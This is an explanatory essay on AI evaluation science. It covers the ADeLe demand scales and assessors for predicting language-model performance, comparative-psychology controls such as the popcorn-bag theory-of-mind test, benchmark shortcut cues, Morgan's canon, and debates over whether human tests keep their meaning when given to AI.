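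People are not good at predicting AI performance unaided. Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier research cites a study by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people did only marginally better than chance at predicting how GPT-4 would perform. Software can do better. In another study they cite, a small language model predicted nearly half of a larger model's failures.

### Eighteen scales and an automatic annotator

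The *Nature* paper replaces hand labelling with rubrics that a language model can apply. Eleven of its 18 rubrics cover "elemental" abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how much work it contains), cover things that make an item harder without requiring a more advanced ability. For example, getting ten easy sums all correct is harder than getting one correct, but needs no better arithmetic. A separate measure from 0 to 100, "unguessability", records how hard it is to get the answer by luck.

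Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three examples of each level. GPT-4o used each rubric to assign every item a level. The final set, ADeLe, has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with 289,944 ratings in total. Based on the counts in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, about a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

Zhou and colleagues want a level to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, they base an item's level on how large a random group of people would have to be before it almost certainly included someone who could answer it: about 10 people at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5. They have not calibrated this against real people, and one of their own examples does not seem to fit. In the Sally–Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the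 subject has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would correspond to a group of about 10,000 people, but most children pass it by about the age of five. Until someone does the calibration, it is safer to treat the levels as a ranking than to accept the paper's claim that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five authors (not including Cheke) rated 50 items on each rubric, with three people rating each item. They discussed the large disagreements and settled the rest by majority vote. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings was 0.86. Zhou and colleagues count anything above 0.7 as good.

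Under the agreement index's usual formula, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would still score about 0.83. GPT-4o's average of 0.86 therefore shows that its ratings were usually close to the human ratings, but not that they usually matched, and each level on these scales is meant to be a tenfold step. The human raters had also helped to develop the method, so agreement among outsiders might be lower. Reassuringly, DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the human ratings almost as well (0.83) and gave similarly accurate predictions.

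### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale using only the items on which no other demand is higher. For level 3 in natural science, for instance, they use items rated 3 for natural science and no more than 3 for anything else. They calculate the model's success rate at each level from 1 to 5 and fit a smooth falling curve to these rates. The area under the curve is the ability, much as in the 2021 definition of capability. The ability is usually also the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4 should fail about half the items at level 4.

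Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected natural-science items correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model would answer less than 40% of the items correctly, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

Profiles can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, although both are meant to measure mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while typical hard OlymMATH items demand about 4 and sometimes 5. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at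 length before answering were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds.

Zhou and colleagues also used these ratings to examine what the 20 benchmarks demand. They found that no benchmark both covered a wide range of levels on the abilities it claimed to test and made only low demands on other abilities. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, varied most in how much text a model had to search through.

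Zhou and colleagues treat two of their 18 ability scales as distinct if many conceivable tasks would need a lot of one ability and little of the other. Among the actual items, only two pairs of demands correlated above 0.8, which suggests that GPT-4o was not simply rating overall difficulty 18 times. These correlations describe the items, though, and a model's abilities could still rise and fall together, as the children's memory scores did with age. The selection rule makes that hard to check, because an item rated 3 for both logical and quantitative reasoning, and no higher for anything else, counts towards both abilities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the curves depend on how demands correlate within the set of items, which qualifies the main paper's statement that ability estimates are completely independent of other tasks. Spatial reasoning has a further problem,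 because among items where it was the highest demand, or tied for highest, those with higher spatial ratings were no harder for the models.

A stronger test would change one demand and hold the others fixed, as the visible-ball controls did in Animal-AI.

### Predicting success on new questions

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. Each assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They compared these assessors with two kinds that used the text of the question instead. One averaged numerical representations of the words, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to make the prediction.

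Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a random item the model got right than for a random item it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every item. On new items from familiar tasks, the ratings gave an AUROC of 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. When the researchers withheld whole tasks from training, the ratings scored 0.81, Llama 0.79 and the word averages 0.74. When they withheld whole benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75 and the other two dropped much further.

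On familiar tasks, the chance of success predicted from the ratings differed from the actual success rate by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for Llama and 3 for the word averages. Once the ratings were done, training an assessor took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

Zhou and colleagues then tried using fewer ratings:

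| Ratings given to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Six ratings predict performance nearly as well as 19, so accurate prediction is not evidence for 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful ratings differ between model families, and that a scale that is of little use today may be useful for later systems. This is a fair reason to keep the full set, but it doesn't show that every scale measures something real. As the last row shows, much of the predictability comes from how unusual, long or guessable a question is, without any rating of the reasoning or knowledge it needs.

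These assessors learn directly from the model's past successes and failures, without using the ability profiles. To test the profiles, Zhou and colleagues used a formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts the differences into probabilities and averages them, with an adjustment for guessing. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76, and its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. The same formula reached only 0.70 with levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals. The profiles therefore help predict performance, but a trained assessor is the better choice for anyone who needs a reliable probability.

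Real use would probably be harder to predict than these tests. The researchers removed items that GPT-4o rated as very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and items on which two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer. This was reasonable because a wrong answer key makes any prediction meaningless, but people ask ambiguous questions, and many useful tasks have no single correct answer. The filtering may also help explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 0.88.

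### Credit, newer models and other uses

Accounts of who led the *Nature* study differ. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents it as work by Microsoft researchers with Princeton and Valencia, while Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says that Cambridge led it. The corresponding authors are Lexin Zhou at Princeton, Xing Xie at Microsoft and Hernández-Orallo, who has posts in Valencia and Cambridge. The paper is best described as a collaboration, and Cheke is one of its 26 authors.

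All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the items correctly, and some abilities in the published profiles are above 5, beyond the levels that the items cover. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had very few good items at level 5 or above and that the scales will need extending. The current items would therefore distinguish poorly between the leading models of late 2026, most of which would probably score near the top. Prediction may also be weaker for strong models. A single assessor trained for all 15 models had an average AUROC of 0.74 on new benchmarks, but only 0.67 for o1.

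*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, reused the rubrics to shorten benchmarks. GPT-4o rated benchmark items on 16 of the scales, and the ratings helped to choose a small subset to run in place of the full benchmark. This saves computing time, and problems with the ability profiles don't affect it because it needs only the item ratings.

In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the *Nature* paper hopes to extend the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. That would bring it closer to the safety aims of *Predictable AI*. The current assessors predict whether an answer will be correct, so a correct answer to a dangerous request would count as a success.

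## The case for controls and construct validity in AI testing, 2023 to 2026

An assessor can predict a language model's successes without explaining how the model reaches its answers. But the predictions became less accurate on less familiar questions, and in an unfamiliar situation it helps to know why a system succeeded before. In a blog post for the CFI, Voudouris illustrates this with a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the mechanism, she could probably open slightly different doors. If she was copying people, she would need to watch someone open the new door first. If she had learned by trial and error, she might fail to open a door that was even slightly different.

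Cheke was one of six colleagues who gave feedback on the post, which grew out of a presentation by the Kinds of Intelligence team. As with the control trays in the jay experiment, the aim is to find a situation in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

### Understating and overstating what AI can do

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (2025), a short comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Voudouris, Cheke and the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz made the general case for testing AI systems in this way. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can emerge in systems with very different structures. Researchers have looked for it in birds, bees, plants and slime moulds, and the three treat whether any AI system has it as a question for experiments. But most psychological tests were made for people, and they can make other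 subjects seem more or less capable than they are.

They give dogs as an example of a subject that researchers underestimated. In early tests of object permanence, an experimenter hid a reward in a movable container, took the container to a new place out of the dog's sight, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Several independent measures from other tasks now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

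Language models may have a similar problem with large sums. They receive text as "tokens", chunks that often contain several characters. If a model receives digits in groups of three from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 999999 becomes 999 and 999. The last groups, 7 and 999, cover different place values, so adding the numbers group by group gives the wrong answer. Grouping from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, so the place values line up. Voudouris and colleagues cite research in which this change greatly improved models' arithmetic. The improvement shows that the format caused many of the errors, but further tests would be needed to show that the models reason about quantities in anything like the way people do.

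They recommend systematically varying the input format and the structure of the task, and finding out what causes a failure before concluding that an ability is missing. In Animal-AI, the visible-ball controls tested whether difficulty with steering could explain a failure.

The standard warning against overstating an ability is Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof while its owner unconsciously gave it cues. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image-recognition systems, which can be more accurate than people on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference. They conclude that the systems mostly rely on superficial features such as textures. Those features usually indicate the right answer in ordinary pictures, so a larger test made of ordinary pictures would not reveal the problem. Researchers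 have to think of ways a system could succeed without the ability being tested, and then design tests in which those ways would fail.

The comment contains no new experiments, and most of its examples are cases where someone eventually found the cause. It gives little guidance on how many rival explanations a researcher should rule out before concluding that a system has an ability.

### The popcorn bag

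A well-known test of theory of mind in language models shows how both errors can arise from the same story. Theory of mind is the ability to track what others know and believe. In the story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character reads the label without looking inside. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Several language models gave this answer, and the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that models could do such tasks about as well as nine-year-old children.

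Tomer Ullman then altered the stories for *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one version the bag was transparent, so the popcorn was visible despite the label. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that the character believed the bag held chocolate.

The table shows what a model would answer under five explanations of its behaviour. The first row gives the correct answers.

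| What the model might be doing | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the character has seen | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Naming whatever is really in the bag | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Repeating the label | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Recalling the answer to the standard story | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Tracking beliefs, but not realising that transparent bags reveal their contents | Chocolate | Chocolate |

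Success with the opaque bag rules out only the second explanation. GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag also counts against the first, which leaves three. The transparent bag would be a poor test by itself, because a model that always named the real contents would pass it without understanding belief.

Voudouris uses the example to warn against crediting models with theory of mind too soon. The models may have trained on the original stories, which are available online, or responded to irrelevant features of the prompt. In another study, adding blank space to the text could change a model's answer. Kosinski later had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new tasks, which reduced the risk of memorised answers. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

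But the last row of the table is also a reason not to dismiss the models too soon. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. If this is why they failed, the altered story tests knowledge of packaging as well as of minds, and their failure resembles the dogs' failure with the movable container.

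GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models that work through a problem in writing before answering, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude. They wrote new stories using the principles behind Ullman's alterations, in case the models had been trained on his. The reasoning models handled altered stories and prompts consistently better. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that they have acquired a fundamentally new form of theory-of-mind reasoning. The popcorn failure is therefore no longer good evidence about what leading models can do, though it remains a useful lesson in test design.

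### Shortcuts in benchmarks

The popcorn story is a single test item. A benchmark may contain thousands, and the same shortcut may work for many of them. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and two colleagues looked for such shortcuts in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects including moral judgement, spatial reasoning and law.

They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the correct option from the wording of each question, using single words, pairs of neighbouring words, or general measures such as readability. These classifiers cannot reason about law or space, so they can succeed only if the wording contains clues to the answer.

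Because the benchmarks offered different numbers of options, the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Pacchiardi and colleagues highlighted the benchmarks on which a classifier had a kappa above 0.2. On a test with two equally common answers, a classifier that is right 60% of the time has a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The wording predicted the answers well on several benchmarks, while on others the classifiers did no better than chance. Language models' scores had a similar spread on the predictable benchmarks and the others, so the predictable ones were not simply the easy ones.

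Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested whether language models were using the same cues. They split each benchmark's test questions into those the classifier had answered correctly and those it had not, and compared language models' scores on the two sets. They had results from 44 models, though not for every model on every benchmark. On benchmarks where the wording was a good guide to the answers, models often did better on the questions the classifier got right. But some models showed little difference on a predictable benchmark, and some showed a large difference on one where the classifier did poorly. The researchers describe their findings as inconclusive.

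The classifiers learned from questions with the answers attached. A language model could pick up the same pattern only if its training data or prompt contained questions from the benchmark or text with similar quirks. The questions that a classifier gets right may also be easier for some unrelated reason. A stronger test would change the telltale words without changing the required reasoning. Niven and Kao did something close to this in 2019 with older language models. One of them, BERT, had been exploiting words such as "not", and the models did poorly on questions where those cues no longer worked.

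Total scores alone are not enough for this kind of analysis. In *Science* in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues, including Cheke, urged AI researchers to publish results item by item and to break scores down by the features of the items. The Clever Hans study needed item-level results for 19 benchmarks. These were already available for seven, but Pacchiardi and colleagues had to obtain them themselves for the other 12.

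### Disagreement over Morgan's canon

A determined critic can nearly always think of another rival explanation, so researchers have to decide what to believe in the meantime. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should attribute an animal's action to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could explain it. This rule is famous in comparative psychology, but researchers in the field disagree about what it means and how useful it is.

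Halina's *Morgan's Canon* (2026) explains that most people now read the rule as a preference for simpler explanations, while others read it as a safeguard against seeing human traits in animals. Morgan himself warned that a simple explanation need not be true. It is also unclear what counts as simple. Explaining a chimpanzee's behaviour by associative learning alone assumes fewer mental processes. But chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so supposing they share human-like causal learning may assume fewer evolutionary changes.

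Benjamin Farrar and colleagues had asked animal-cognition researchers about the canon in a survey published in 2021 as *The hidden side of animal cognition research*. About a fifth of those invited replied, and 70.5% of these 210 researchers agreed somewhat or strongly that the canon was important when interpreting results. In written comments, 30 stressed the importance of parsimony, while 16 criticised the canon or qualified their support. One wrote that it often increases bias.

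Cheke co-wrote a 2025 survey on the same subject with Voudouris, Farrar and Halina. According to Halina, the scientists surveyed, unlike some of the published literature, did not seem to treat the canon as a line between associative learning and "real" cognition. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, says researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly than in the past.

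Some of Cheke's collaborators would give simplicity a smaller role. Voudouris (2026), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, argues that simplicity helps researchers think of hypotheses but that they should not use it to choose between them. In *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, Voudouris, Cheke and Halina make the related point that common-sense explanations are often the simplest for people to understand, which is no reason to prefer them.

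AI researchers therefore cannot borrow a settled rule for preferring the least impressive explanation by default. Halina describes a narrower rule that is easier to defend, which is to rule out a simple process first when there is independent evidence that the subject has it. Such evidence exists for associative learning in nearly all vertebrates, and probably for memorising text and relying on surface wording in language models. Researchers have good reason to control for memorisation and surface wording, but until they have done so, they should treat the explanation of a result as open.

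### Whether human tests keep their meaning

Controls are of limited use if a test built for people measures something else, or nothing in particular, when a machine takes it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

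Psychologists develop a test by giving it to a sample of people and checking how the answers relate to the trait they want to measure. In a simple model, the score on item *i* is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that members of both groups with the same level of the trait must have the same distribution of scores. Nobody can assume this holds between people and language models, because αᵢ and λᵢ come from human samples. The trait itself may not exist in a machine, or may take a different form.

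A model's average score on a personality test can be close to the human average but mean very little. If a model answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 to every statement, it scores 4 for extraversion on "I am talkative" and 2 on "I am quiet", which is reverse-scored. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds of statement, the model's average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66). A researcher who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the model had a normal personality.

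This objection is serious for Cheke's field, and her own earlier results support it. Tests that psychologists all describe as measuring episodic memory correlated only weakly in adults and children, so it would be surprising if such labels applied unchanged to machines. Controls can show that a model is not just repeating a label, but they cannot show that it is using the same ability as a child.

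The best reply is to make a smaller claim. A researcher can establish that a model's answers depend on what a character has seen, and use this to predict its answers to new stories, without placing the model and a child on a common scale. Comparative psychologists also redesign tests to suit the subject, as they did for dogs, rather than assume that the human version will work. Sühr and colleagues similarly want researchers to change one feature of a question and observe the effect on the same model. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what population of models a test should be calibrated on, or what a representative sample would be. An experiment on one model can proceed without settling either question.

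The reply does not justify claims that a model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old. It also does not fully justify the larger aim of Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz to compare cognition in people, animals and machines, because such a comparison needs evidence that the tests measure the same thing in each. The general scales need the same evidence, since their levels are meant to correspond to the abilities of human groups.

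### Whether behaviour can reveal what produces it

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects to relying on behaviour, however good the test. He traces the habit to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of whether their conversation is distinguishable from a person's. The philosopher Ned Block showed that a machine could pass any test of its outputs without reasoning if it looked up its replies in a table so large that it contained a suitable one for every possible input.

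People could in principle be lookup tables too, but Konigsberg points out that there is other evidence about people. When someone reports pain, the listener knows that the speaker has a nervous system, learned what pain is in childhood, and shares the listener's evolutionary history. With a machine, the inference has to rest on behaviour alone.

The same difficulty has arisen in research on food-storing birds. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe two computer models that Brea and colleagues (2023) built to simulate caching. One model can replay past experiences. The other links cues about place and time with motivational states such as hunger, and it can store what the bird hid, and where and when, without replaying anything. Both matched how real birds behaved in the laboratory.

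Part of the reply comes from Konigsberg's own account of how psychologists learned to study mental processes. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object at different angles. Response time rose linearly with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, which suggested that people were rotating an image of the object in their minds. This evidence was still behavioural, but it came from a pattern across conditions that correct answers alone would not have revealed.

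Control conditions and analyses of which items a system fails work in the same way. Konigsberg's argument is therefore much stronger against inferring "reasoning" from a benchmark total than against controlled experiments. Models that predict the same results for every existing experiment can also predict different results for a new one, as the explanations of the popcorn story did once the bag became transparent. No real system could store a reply to every possible question, so success on new items makes pure lookup implausible, though a system may still have memorised parts of the task.

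Part of the objection still stands, because experiments can eliminate only the explanations somebody has thought of. With AI systems, researchers can often also examine or alter the internal computation. Voudouris's blog post contrasts the psychological approach with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its inner workings. Konigsberg's argument is a good reason to combine the two. Behavioural experiments can narrow the list of candidate processes, and researchers can use interpretability to look for the ones that are left.

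### Similar demands elsewhere

These demands predate the work of Cheke and her co-authors. Psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues showed that a language-processing model could beat chance on some benchmarks even without the part of each item needed to work out the answer.

Many AI researchers now share this concern. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring problems in how they defined, tested and scored abilities. Burnell, who led the *Science* article on reporting, also led work on a cognitive framework for evaluating AI that Google DeepMind published in 2026.

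Researchers agree on the problem but do not yet have a common standard. Educational and psychological testers share a handbook that covers how to define an ability, validate a test for a given population and report its errors. Sühr and colleagues know of no widely adopted equivalent for AI benchmarks and suggest using the handbook as a starting point.
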